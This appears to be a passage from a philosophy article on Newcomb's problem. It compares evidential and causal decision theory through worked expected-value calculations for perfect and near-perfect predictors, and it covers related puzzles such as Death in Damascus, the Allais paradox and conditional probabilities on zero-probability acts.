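P(A > S|A) = P((A > S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S|A)

The credence in the counterfactual has collapsed into an ordinary conditional probability, and the expected utility into V. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's credence that two-boxing would pay $1,001,000 is q before they condition on two-boxing and 0 afterward. With the later credences, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000. The proposal gives the excluded outcome no weight, but it also removes the case for two-boxing. That is awkward for Egan, who agrees with causal decision theorists that the chooser should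 take both boxes. Fusco adds that replacing Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals with Lewis's, which concern chances, does not prevent the collapse.

Causal decision theorists can then say that Egan's argument was really the evidential one. They never agreed that the chooser should decide based on what the act will be evidence of.

### Dominance

Many people find two-boxing appealing because of the dominance argument, which uses no probabilities. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

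As the exam example showed, an argument of this form can go badly wrong. Spencer and Wells give a sharper example, in which an extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. She has excellent reason to believe him, and a new windshield costs $1,000.

| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000 |

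Refusing is better by $10 in each column, but she should obviously pay. Her payment affects which column she ends up in.

Spencer and Wells therefore distinguish dominance from causal dominance, which applies only if the chooser knows they cannot influence which state obtains. The moviegoer does influence the state of her windshield, so causal dominance does not apply to her choice. The person in front of the boxes cannot influence their contents, so two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, even if the predictor is perfect. Causal dominance also follows from the causal formula. When the chooser cannot influence the state, an act with a better outcome in every state must have a better outcome on average, whatever credences the chooser assigns to the states.

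The perfect predictor gives evidential decision theorists a strong reply. The left-hand column of the Newcomb table compares one-boxing with a full box to two-boxing with a full box, and the right-hand column compares two-boxing with an empty box to one-boxing with an empty box. The first outcome in each comparison may happen, but the chooser is certain that the second will not, so it has probability zero. Once the outcomes with probability zero are removed, one-boxing yields a million dollars and two-boxing yields a thousand.

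The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists find one-boxing plainly rational for this reason, and that Sobel disagreed. He held that certainty about the prediction does not change the character of the problem, because a one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

Suppose that the extortionist always keeps his word and the moviegoer is certain of it. She then assigns probability zero to paying and finding the windshield broken, and to refusing and finding it intact. Her table has zeros in the same pattern as the Newcomb table, one in each column, and everybody agrees that she should ignore the dominance argument. An evidential decision theorist can say that the zeros are the reason, and then apply the same explanation to the boxes.

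A causal decision theorist explains the moviegoer's case differently, by whether the act influences the state, and treats the zero probabilities as a side issue. Refusing to pay influences whether the moviegoer's windshield gets broken, so if she refuses and comes back to a broken one, she can truly say that paying would have saved her $990. Two-boxing has no influence on what is in the opaque box, so a two-boxer who finds it empty would have ended up with no money at all by one-boxing.

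Both explanations fit the extortionist example, so it cannot settle the argument about the boxes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that each camp accuses the other of something like the exam student's mistake, using the wrong states in the decision table. The accusation persuades only people who already accept the accuser's test for which states are right.

### No Difference and Death in Damascus

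In No Difference, the causal calculation has a simpler job than in Newcomb's problem, because the two acts always pay the same. Lefty and Righty each hold $100 if the prediction was Lefty and $10 if it was Righty. Let r be the chooser's credence that they will take Lefty. Imaging on Lefty moves the probability 1 − r from taking Righty with $10 in each box to taking Lefty with $10 in each box. Imaging on Righty moves the probability r from taking Lefty with $100 in each box to taking Righty with $100 in each box. The results are:

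U(Lefty) = 100r + 10(1 − r) = 10 + 90r

U(Righty) = 100r + 10(1 − r) = 10 + 90r

If r = 0.3, each box is worth 37, so even a one-dollar fee for taking Lefty would be a reason to take Righty. As before, each sum includes an outcome that the chooser has ruled out, but this is hard to see as a flaw when the boxes have identical contents.

Death in Damascus, a case Gallow takes from Gibbard and Harper, is much harder for the causal theory. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city the traveller will choose and is waiting there. Nothing the traveller does now will make Death move. Gallow assigns a utility of 1 to surviving and 0 to dying, and assumes the prediction is perfect.

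Since the traveller is certain that Death will be in the city they choose, V is 0 for both cities. The causal values are different. Going to Aleppo would save the traveller if Death is in Damascus, and the traveller's credence that Death is in Damascus equals their credence that they will go there. So:

U(Aleppo) = P(Damascus)

U(Damascus) = P(Aleppo)

A traveller who is 70 percent confident of going to Damascus calculates that Aleppo is worth 0.7 and Damascus 0.3. All of that 0.7 comes from the case where the traveller goes to Aleppo while Death waits in Damascus, and the traveller gives that case probability zero. If the traveller then becomes more confident of going to Aleppo than to Damascus, Damascus has the higher value. The two values are equal only when the traveller considers going to either city equally likely.

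Now add a toll on the Aleppo road that lowers the traveller's utility by 0.2. At 70 percent confidence in Damascus, U(Aleppo) is still 0.5 and U(Damascus) is 0.3, so the causal calculation favours paying to go to a city where the traveller is certain to die. Gallow complained that an evidential chooser would waste $90 on Lefty, and here a causal chooser seems to waste the toll in the same way.

Gallow's defence starts from the view of a friend who knows where Death is. If Death is in Aleppo and the traveller is heading there, the friend will think that going to Damascus would save the traveller's life, even though she knows the traveller will not turn round. She would never say that the choice of city makes no difference. In No Difference, the chooser can control their own expectations but not the money. The traveller cannot avoid expecting to die, but has some control over whether they die,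 because the other road leads away from Death. Gallow thinks we mistakenly infer "I will die whatever I do" from "I am certain to die".

Gallow is right that the second statement doesn't follow from the first, but his defence relies heavily on the friend's knowledge. She can say which city is safe, while the traveller can't act on the advice "go to the other one". He himself considers it a defect of causal decision theory that its advice changes with the traveller's predictions about their own choice. He defends only the theory's claim that, on either road, the other city has more to offer.

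The same defect appears when a fairy godmother predicts the traveller's choice and leaves cake in the predicted city. Here U(Aleppo) = P(Aleppo) and U(Damascus) = P(Damascus), so the causal calculation favours whichever city the traveller already expects to visit. Newcomb's problem with the penalty is similar, but the tipping point is a probability of 1/6,001 instead of one half.

In Death in Damascus, every option is hopeless according to evidential decision theory, so bad advice costs the traveller only the toll. Spencer and Wells describe a case with a better option. The chooser may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor called the Frustrater has already put a total of $100 in the boxes. If it predicted that the chooser would take one of the boxes, it put all the money in the other. If it predicted that the chooser would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

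The boxes hold $100 between them in every state, so U(A) and U(B) always add up to 100. At least one of them must therefore be 50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's 40. Spencer and Wells still think that a rational chooser must take the envelope. If we make the Frustrater's prediction perfect, their verdict becomes very hard to reject, because anyone who takes a box is certain to get nothing, and all of the boxes' causal value comes from outcomes that the chooser has ruled out.

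Spencer and Wells remain two-boxers, but they reject both the rule of maximising U and causal dominance. They argue for two-boxing from a principle that ties rational choice to guidance and actual value. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser knows which act has the greater actual value. Someone facing the Frustrater knows only that the envelope is not the best of the three options, and cannot tell which box is best.

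## Whether certainty differs from near-certainty

Evidential and causal decision theory each recommend the same choice for a perfect predictor as for an excellent one. In their formulas, the evidential case for one-boxing grows steadily as the predictor's accuracy rises to 100 percent, while the causal case for two-boxing stays the same.

### The two advantages at any accuracy

Let r be the probability that the prediction is correct, the same for either choice. Then P(full|one-box) = r and P(full|two-box) = 1 − r, which gives:

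V(one-box) = r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 0 = 1,000,000r

V(two-box) = (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

V(one-box) − V(two-box) = (2r − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

The factor 2r − 1 is r minus (1 − r), which is how much more probable the million is given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The final 1,000 is the money a one-boxer leaves in the transparent box.

The causal formula uses the same credence in a full box for both acts, so its result does not depend on r.

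| Accuracy r | Evidential advantage of one-boxing | Causal advantage of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5005 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 799,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 979,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 997,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 999,000 | 1,000 |

Each percentage point of accuracy adds 20,000 to the evidential advantage, whether it takes the predictor from 50 percent to 51 or from 99 to 100. A predictor that errs once in a billion predictions gives one-boxing an advantage only a fifth of a cent smaller than a perfect predictor does. (A jump does occur if the chooser can see into the opaque box, because one of the acts may then have probability zero.)

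The break-even accuracy of 0.5005 depends on the prizes. If the opaque box may hold M dollars and the transparent box holds K, the two acts tie when the accuracy r = 1/2 + K/(2M). Increasing the sum in the transparent box to $990,000 raises the break-even accuracy to 0.995. An evidential chooser should then take both boxes at 99 percent accuracy, where two-boxing leads by $10,000, and only the opaque box at 100 percent, where one-boxing leads by $10,000. With these prizes, certainty and near-certainty lead to different choices only because the break-even accuracy lies between them, not because of anything special about r = 1.

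The accuracy at which the two choices tie also depends on how the chooser values money. Nozick remarked in Gardner's column that the readers who arrived at 0.5005 had assumed that utility rises in proportion to dollars. If it rises with the square root of dollars instead, so that a million is worth about 32 times as much as a thousand, the tie comes at about 0.508. William Riker, a political scientist, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers merely have different utility curves. Nozick replied that people who disagree about the boxes need not disagree about ordinary gambles, where a difference in their curves would show.

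### Nozick and the predictor who sees the future

Nozick raised the case of certainty in his 1969 article. If the prediction is sure to be right, a person naturally reasons that taking one box brings a million and taking both brings a thousand, and so takes one. But Nozick favoured two-boxing, and he asked whether someone with his view would want the decision to depend on a tiny chance of error. He also asked how certainty about the prediction could take away the force of the dominance argument.

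Nozick did allow one-boxing against a predictor who looks into the future and sees the choice. Such a being is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander who watches the chooser open a box, and in that case, Nozick says, "You take only what is in the second box" (quoted in Craig 1987, *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*).

This concession is about how the predictor works, though it is easy to mistake for one about accuracy. Nozick's remark would still apply to a being who sees the future only as well as a bystander sees the present. Such a being could make mistakes, since bystanders sometimes misperceive what is in front of them. The remark would not apply to a being who predicted perfectly by measuring brains, because its predictions would be based on the state of the brain before the choice and not on the choice itself.

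Accuracy and method may still be connected in practice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns to become accurate enough for the two theories to conflict, and that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. But Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious, and its experience would be indistinguishable from the real participant's.

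Someone deliberating about the boxes would then have to consider that they might be the simulation, in which case their choice causes the prediction. Suppose they give this a credence of only 1 percent and care about what the real participant takes home. One-boxing has an expected gain of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, because a simulated choice of one box causes the predictor to put the million in place. Two-boxing has an expected gain of 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the causal calculation now favours one-boxing.

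So causal decision theory's advice can change as accuracy rises, if the chooser takes the rising accuracy as evidence of a different mechanism. On the figures above, it changes once the record raises the chooser's credence in simulation to about one in a thousand, which can happen before r reaches 1. Neal's argument depends on the claim that no method other than conscious simulation could predict so well, and someone who can imagine a brain scan that predicts as well without it will not accept that claim.

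If the mechanism stays the same, causal decision theorists have no reason to treat certainty as a separate case. Gibbard and Harper's formula evaluates each act by what it would bring about with the prediction held fixed, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the result. Even so, Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988) are both devoted to the perfect predictor. Sobel, a two-boxer, held that certainty does not change the character of the problem.

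### The certainty effect

Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to let the choice depend on whether the predictor is infallible, by which he means certainly actually correct. Evidential and causal decision theorists can agree on this point. Ahmed also argues that the temptation to let the choice depend on infallibility is an instance of a well-documented cognitive illusion. His references to the economist Maurice Allais and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggest that he means the certainty effect, people's tendency to give more weight to an increase in probability that makes a gain certain than to an equal increase that leaves it uncertain.

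Allais devised the best-known example in 1953. In it, one of 100 numbered lottery tickets will be drawn. A person chooses first between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A is a sure million, and D over C, because a 10 percent chance is almost as good as an 11 percent chance and the prize is five times larger. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. So any reason to prefer A to B is equally a reason to prefer C to D.

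Under expected utility theory, if getting nothing has a utility of zero, preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Preferring D to C requires it to be smaller, so no utilities can satisfy both preferences. In the first choice, B carries a 1 percent risk of getting nothing and A carries none, and people give that 1 percent far more weight than they give the same 1 percent in the second choice.

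Similarly, suppose the predictor is perfect, but there is a 1 percent chance that a fire will destroy the money in both boxes, whichever choice the person makes. One-boxing then brings a 99 percent chance of $1,000,000 and two-boxing a 99 percent chance of $1,000, with a 1 percent chance of nothing in either case. The risk of fire gives someone who would otherwise take one box no reason to switch, since it is equally bad for both choices.

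If we remove the fire and lower the predictor's accuracy to 99 percent, a one-boxer's prospects don't change. A two-boxer's 1 percent chance of nothing becomes a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000, which raises the expected payoff of two-boxing by $10,010. The expected advantage of one-boxing therefore falls from $989,010 to $979,000. A person who one-boxes against the perfect predictor because of what one-boxers can expect should therefore also one-box when the predictor is 99 percent accurate.

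One might defend the Allais choices on the grounds that drawing ticket 1 after turning down a sure million would be miserable, and that it may be reasonable to give up some expected money to avoid that risk. A one-boxer at 99 percent accuracy runs a similar risk of opening an empty box, and certainty removes it. But the disappointment would have to be as bad as losing $97.9 million to change the choice, because one-boxing leads by $979,000 in expected value and the chance of an empty box is 1 in 100.

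People who take both boxes when the predictor is 99 percent accurate, but only one when it is 100 percent accurate, are the most likely to treat certainty as special. They have two possible reasons for taking both boxes at 99 percent. They may hope to be the exception who gets everything, but that is a poor reason, because it gives up a 99 percent chance of $1,000,000 for a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000. Or they may take both because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000, but that reason applies equally at 100 percent.

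Isaac Asimov gave a third reason in a letter to Gardner. He would take both boxes without hesitation, to show his willingness to gamble on God's "nonomniscience" and on his own free will. That is a gamble only for someone who thinks God might be wrong, so complete certainty would matter for a chooser with Asimov's motives. But such a chooser wants something besides the money, and the usual statement of the problem assumes that the chooser wants only money. Nozick noted that nobody had written in to argue instead for one-boxing on the grounds that it would either win a million or prove the Being fallible, and that either result would be welcome.

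### When no chance of the larger prize remains

Certainty rules out the best outcome in the table, which is a better argument for treating it as special than the hope of being an exception. At any accuracy below 100 percent, a two-boxer who is told about the poor record of two-boxers can answer that this time might be different. The odds are against it, but the best outcome is still possible. At 100 percent the chooser has ruled it out, and it seems perverse to give up a million dollars for a comparison with something that will not happen.

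The argument for one-boxing also changes, from relying on odds at 99 percent to relying on logic alone at 100 percent. Since the prediction is correct, the chooser can deduce that the opaque box is empty if she takes both boxes and full if she takes only that one. Terence Horgan, a philosopher who defended one-boxing, thought that this made a difference. He granted that the contents of the box do not depend causally on the act. But he held that they depend on it logically for a chooser who is completely certain that the prediction is correct, and that in this limit case the logical dependence clearly takes precedence.

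A two-boxer can accept every step of the logic. Two-boxers already expect to leave with only $1,000, and certainty just raises their confidence to 100 percent. If high confidence gave them no reason to leave $1,000 behind, it is hard to see why the last 1 percent should. A chooser in No Difference who is certain of the prediction can make the same kind of inference and deduce "if I take Lefty, I will get $100". Someone who thinks it foolish to pay for Lefty will not change their mind because the deduction is valid.

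Horgan's case for one-boxing does not depend entirely on the predictor being perfect. As Craig reports it, Horgan also argued that a chooser who is overwhelmingly convinced of the being's accuracy, and so virtually certain that it predicted correctly, should treat worlds where it errs as irrelevant to the decision. If "virtually certain" is enough to set those worlds aside, the chooser should treat a predictor with a 1 in a billion error rate the same way as a perfect one.

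The argument is stronger if "no longer a possibility" means more than that the chooser has ruled out the outcome. Craig distinguishes a God who is never in fact mistaken from one who could not have been mistaken. Ahmed's definition covers only the weaker claim. A predictor who could not have been wrong might restrict what the chooser can do, and that could matter even to a chooser who was only 99 percent confident that the predictor was of this kind.

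### Reliable overall, unreliable about two-boxers

So far r has been the accuracy for each choice. But "the predictor is 99 percent reliable" can also mean that it is right in 99 percent of all cases, and this kind of near-certainty does differ from certainty. Isaac Levi pointed out the difference in 1975, in an article reprinted as Levi (1978), *Newcomb's many problems*. According to Neal, Levi took the predictor's high reliability to mean high overall accuracy. He concluded that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution, because the evidential calculation needs the accuracy for each choice.

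The predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody can be 99 percent accurate overall, yet V recommends two-boxing.

In general, let a be the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and b its accuracy for two-boxers. The evidential advantage of one-boxing becomes:

V(one-box) − V(two-box) = (a + b − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if a and b add up to more than 1.001. For the predictor that always forecasts one-boxing, a = 1 and b = 0, so the sum is just too low. A predictor that is right about 60 percent of one-boxers and 60 percent of two-boxers is much less impressive overall, but its accuracies add up to 1.2, and the expected payoff from one-boxing is 199,000 higher.

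Neal answers Levi by requiring the same accuracy for both choices, reasoning that the problem is meant to concern the predictor's skill, regardless of how many people choose each way. Nozick's original description also suggests this, since it includes a record for each choice. As Craig recounts it, Nozick asks the reader to suppose that everyone who previously took one box got the million, and that all the "shrewdies" who took both got only $1,000. A perfect record compiled entirely from one-boxers would be no evidence that the predictor can recognise a two-boxer.

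How high must overall accuracy be before it guarantees that V favours one-boxing? The answer depends on how likely the chooser thinks each act is. Let e be the overall probability of an error and m the chooser's credence in the less likely act, and suppose that e is no greater than m. The worst case for one-boxing is that all the errors fall on the less likely act, which gives that act an error rate of e/m. The advantage of one-boxing is then:

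(1 − e/m) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

For a chooser who is 99 percent confident of one-boxing, m = 0.01, and the guaranteed minimum is as follows.

| Overall accuracy | Highest possible error rate for two-boxers | Minimum evidential advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | −1,000 |
| 99.5% | 50% | 499,000 |
| 99.9% | 10% | 899,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 999,000 |

An accuracy of 99.9 percent is enough for this chooser, but not for one who is 99.9 percent confident of one-boxing, because the predictor could again be wrong about every two-boxer. Any accuracy short of 100 percent has the same problem if the chooser is confident enough of one-boxing. At 100 percent, e = 0, so e/m is zero for any m above zero. Only perfect overall accuracy therefore settles the evidential calculation without information about how likely the chooser is to one-box.

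Errors can also be concentrated in one group of people rather than in one of the acts. Suppose that 2 percent of people are so erratic that the predictor does no better than a coin toss with them, while it is always right about the other 98 percent. If half of each group one-boxes, the predictor is 99 percent accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers. But someone who knows they are erratic should use an accuracy of 0.5 for their own case. V(one-box) is then 500,000 and V(two-box) is 501,000, so even an evidential chooser should take both boxes.

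Neal excludes such cases by stipulating that nothing the participant knows about themselves should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given their choice. This stipulation is unnecessary if the participant is certain that the prediction is correct, because if they thought they might belong to a group about which the predictor is sometimes wrong, their overall probability of an error would be above zero.

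## When one of the choices itself has probability zero

The evidential values of $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing hold for every q strictly between 0 and 1. At either end of that range, one of the values disappears. Suppose a chooser is certain that the prediction is right and also certain that they will one-box, so q = 1. Their credence in two-boxing is then 0, and the ratio for a full box becomes:

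P(full|two-box) = P(two-box and full) / P(two-box) = 0 / 0

Zero divided by zero has no answer. Dividing 12 by 4 means finding the number that gives 12 when multiplied by 4, but every number gives 0 when multiplied by 0. V(two-box) is therefore undefined, rather than zero or very low, so V(one-box), which is still 1,000,000, can't be compared with it.

A mismatch outcome also has probability zero, but that zero does no damage as long as the act itself has some probability.

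| Credence in one-boxing | P(two-box and full) | P(two-box) | P(full\|two-box) | V(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0/0.4 = 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0/0.01 = 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined | undefined |

A chooser with q = 0.99 expects to two-box in one case out of a hundred and is certain that the box is empty in every such case. If q = 1, the chooser gives two-boxing probability zero, so there are no two-boxing cases in which to assess how likely the box is to be empty.

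The causal calculation still works at q = 1 because it involves no division. Imaging on two-boxing moves all the probability from one-boxing with a full box to two-boxing with a full box. U(one-box) is 1,000,000 and U(two-box) is 1,001,000.

### How a chooser could become certain

Someone might be certain of one-boxing out of habit or because of a promise. Pruss (2026) describes a chooser who becomes certain of their choice just by being rational. The chooser picks one of two coins, F or L, and gets $5 if it lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Coin F lands heads half the time and coin L a quarter of the time, so F is worth $3 and L is worth $2. A perfectly rational chooser takes F. But a chooser who knows that they are perfectly rational gives L probability zero, so L's expected value is undefined and they have no basis for preferring F. Then nothing guarantees that they will take F, so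 L has some probability again, its expected value is defined, and the same reasoning repeats.

Pruss thinks causal decision theorists have the same problem with the coins. They avoid it in Newcomb's problem, where each act has a definite payoff once the contents of the box are fixed.

One could leave any act with probability zero out of the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, adopt this convention in their evidential formula and point out that a chooser who is certain she will one-box, or certain she will two-box, will then do so. They credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the observation that an evidential chooser with extreme enough credences can be made to do anything. If she is certain that she will take $1 when she could have $100, she takes the $1, because taking the $100 is left out of the comparison. Similarly, someone facing a perfect predictor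 who is certain of two-boxing takes both boxes and gets $1,000, without calculating that one-boxing is worth $1,000,000.

### Lewis's three cases

The undefined value also threatens a proof in Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. When one-boxers point to their millions, two-boxers answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Lewis tried to put one-boxers in the same position by asking whether a predictor could reward choices that are irrational by evidential standards. This predictor announces that it will leave the million exactly when it expects the choice that V rates lower. If V rates the choices equally, it never leaves the million. The chooser knows the policy and is convinced that the prediction is correct.

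Since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000, one-boxing has a higher V rating than two-boxing exactly when P(full|one-box) > P(full|two-box) + 0.001. Lewis goes through the three possible ratings, which work out as follows with a perfect predictor.

| Suppose V rates | Then the predictor fills the box for | P(full\|one-box) | P(full\|two-box) | But then V rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing lower | Predicted one-boxers | 1 | 0 | One-boxing higher |
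| Both equal | Nobody | 0 | 0 | Two-boxing higher |
| Two-boxing lower | Predicted two-boxers | 0 | 1 | Two-boxing higher |

Every row contradicts itself, so no predictor can carry out the policy. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, the contradictions appear at any accuracy of 0.5005 or more. They arise because V measures news value. Once the chooser expects a large enough reward for an act, the act is good news and no longer has the lower V. Lewis concluded that a predictor would have to surprise the chooser to reward an act with the lower V.

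When Lewis presented the proof, someone objected that the first row describes a possible situation. An evidential chooser reasons: "I'm going to do whatever V recommends, so there is almost certainly no million for me. I should therefore take both boxes and get my thousand." This chooser gives one-boxing probability zero, so P(full|one-box) is undefined, not 1, and the contradiction in the first row doesn't arise.

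Lewis replied that someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure what they will do. Once they are sure, they have no decision left to make, and the distinction between what V recommends and what it rejects is undefined. Until then, they must be unsure of their own credences, their utilities, or the standard of rationality they will follow. Lewis thought they were most likely to be unsure of the standard. In that case, they cannot assume, as the objection requires, that they will do whatever V recommends.

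Another weakness of the objection is that it requires V(one-box) to be lower than V(two-box), but V(one-box) is undefined if one-boxing has probability zero. The chooser in the objection may well take both boxes, but not because two-boxing has the higher evidential value.

Lewis's reply also has a drawback, because it implies that people who know they will follow V, and know what it recommends, have nothing left to deliberate about. Pruss's rational chooser is in this position.

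### A see-through box

Deliberating with an open mind does not always prevent the breakdown. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a variant of Newcomb's problem from Gibbard and Harper in which the chooser learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the other $1,000, as if the box were see-through.

The predictor's rule must be worded so that a correct prediction is always possible. The rule "fill the box if the chooser will one-box" doesn't ensure this, because a contrary person might take both boxes on seeing the million and only the empty box on seeing nothing, and then no prediction about them could be correct. Instead, the predictor puts in $1,000,000 if it predicts that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and otherwise it leaves the box empty.

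Let s be the chooser's credence, before looking, that they would take both boxes on seeing the million, and let r be the predictor's accuracy about either kind of person. The probability that the chooser sees the million and takes both boxes is s(1 − r), because the predictor must have made a mistake. The probability that they see it and one-box is (1 − s)r. After seeing the million, their credence in two-boxing is therefore:

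P(two-box|full) = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)r]

If s = 0.5, this equals 1 − r.

| Accuracy r | Credence in two-boxing after seeing the million | V(one-box) | V(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | Undefined |

For every accuracy below 1, V(two-box) is 1,001,000, because the chooser already knows the million is there and two-boxing can't be evidence against it. Greene agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an evidential chooser takes both boxes here, as a causal chooser does. An accurate predictor will foresee this, so evidential choosers will seldom see the million.

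If the predictor's accuracy is exactly 1, a chooser who sees the million can infer that they will leave the $1,000 behind. Two-boxing then has probability zero, even if the chooser was undecided before looking.

The value missing from the last row depends on how we approach the ideal case, so we can't simply fill in the 1,001,000 that appears in every other row. Suppose the predictor is certain to be right, but the chooser's eyesight is slightly unreliable, so that an empty box looks full once in a million times. The prediction is now about what the chooser would do on seeming to see the million. Anyone who seems to see it and takes both boxes must be looking at an empty box, because the predictor filled the box only for people who would leave the $1,000. V(two-box) is therefore 1,000 and V(one-box) is 1,000,000, however rare the failures of eyesight are.

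Both routes lead to a perfect predictor and perfect eyesight, but evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing all the way along one and one-boxing on the other. If the predictor and the eyes are equally likely to fail, a chooser who seems to see the million and two-boxes has an even chance that the box is really full, so V(two-box) is 501,000. The limit depends on which certainty the chooser gives up first, so we can't use it to decide what to do when the predictor and the eyesight are both perfect.

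The problem arises only after the chooser looks. Before then, all the probabilities are available, and with a perfect predictor, being someone who would leave the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000, while being someone who would take it is worth $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory that keeps this earlier comparison. A chooser who follows it considers what would happen if their decision procedure gave each answer, and leaves the $1,000 even when they can see the million.

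### Conditional probability without the ratio

The problem might lie in the ratio definition rather than in evidential decision theory. Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the ratio formula does not adequately analyse conditional probability, because every assignment of probabilities has trouble spots. One kind of trouble spot is a genuine possibility with probability zero. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that it hits exactly the centre point is zero. Given that it hits the centre, the probability that it hits the left half of the outer ring is plainly zero too, but the ratio is 0/0.

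One alternative is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, does this. It gives P(A|B) a value even when P(B) = 0, and it agrees with the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) whenever P(B) > 0.

With such a function, a chooser who is certain of one-boxing can have a credence in a full box given two-boxing. Call it x. Then:

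V(two-box) = 1,000,000x + 1,000

One-boxing is better if x is below 0.999, and two-boxing is better if x is above it. The chooser's unconditional certainties don't determine x. The chooser could think, "If I do take both boxes, the predictor will have foreseen it," and set x at 0, or think, "The box is full, and if I do take both boxes, the predictor will have made its first mistake," and set x at 1. Pruss (2015) explains in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* that there is no logical connection between the unconditional probabilities and the probabilities conditional on something with probability zero. One can take the probabilities conditional on zero-probability events from one Popper function and combine them with the rest of another.

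So primitive conditional probabilities give V(two-box) a value, but do not determine which value is right. An evidential decision theorist can answer that the ordinary description of a perfect predictor suggests x = 0, since the predictor is supposed to be right about two-boxers as well as one-boxers. That is reasonable, but the description now has to include a belief about what two-boxing would indicate, because being certain that the prediction is right is no longer enough.

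The result is different when the box is see-through. If the chooser has learned that the box is full, V(two-box) depends on the probability that the box is full given that it is full and that they two-box. A Popper function makes this probability 1 unless it treats the condition like a contradiction, so V(two-box) is 1,001,000 and the chooser should take both boxes. They remain certain of the million and suppose that the predictor was wrong. If they have learned only that the box looks full, they must again choose between trusting their eyes and trusting the predictor.

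### Credences about one's own choice

Perhaps the mistake was to give the chooser any credence about their own choice. Someone with no credence in two-boxing does not have a credence of zero in it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses of this kind. On the weak thesis, people choosing between options do not give any of them probability 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, which Spohn and Isaac Levi defended, they do not give them any probabilities.

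The weak thesis resembles Lewis's reply and would keep q strictly between 0 and 1 in the original problem. The strong thesis seems to be a bigger problem for evidential decision theory, because without P(two-box) there is no ratio to calculate. Rabinowicz answers that people's credences can have gaps, so a chooser can have a credence in a full box given two-boxing but none in two-boxing itself, as long as the gap could be filled consistently.

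This works well for the perfect predictor. Any q strictly between 0 and 1 gives both choices positive probability and yields the same evidential values, so a chooser with no q can use those values too. It does not help someone who has seen the million, because two-boxing with a full box has probability zero for every q. Rabinowicz suggests relaxing the requirement to allow credences conditional on acts with probability zero, but then we must again decide which credences to choose.

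A gap in the chooser's credences also spreads. Rabinowicz notes that anyone with a credence in an event that depends probabilistically on their act can work backwards to a credence in the act. For the boxes, the calculation is:

P(one-box) = [P(full) − P(full|two-box)] / [P(full|one-box) − P(full|two-box)] = [P(full) − 0] / [1 − 0] = P(full)

So on the strong thesis, a chooser facing a perfect predictor can't have a credence that the box is full. Two-boxing still has a causal value $1,000 higher than one-boxing, because the difference is the same for every credence. But if two-boxing with a full box carries the $5,000,000 penalty, the causal advice depends on that credence, so a chooser without one gets no advice.

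Levi defends the strong thesis with an argument about betting. Suppose a chooser prefers one-boxing, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she one-boxes. She can accept the bet and then one-box, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $100. If her credence is the rate at which she will bet, she is certain that she will one-box. Levi concludes that two-boxing would then not be an option for her. The rational options and the available options would always be the same, so a theory of rational choice would never rule anything out.

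Rabinowicz accepts that the chooser has no ordinary betting rate for her own options, but he denies that this leaves her without credences about them. A bet on tomorrow's weather can reveal her credence because offering the bet doesn't affect the weather. But a bet on one-boxing gives her a new reason to one-box, so offering it changes the credence it was meant to measure.

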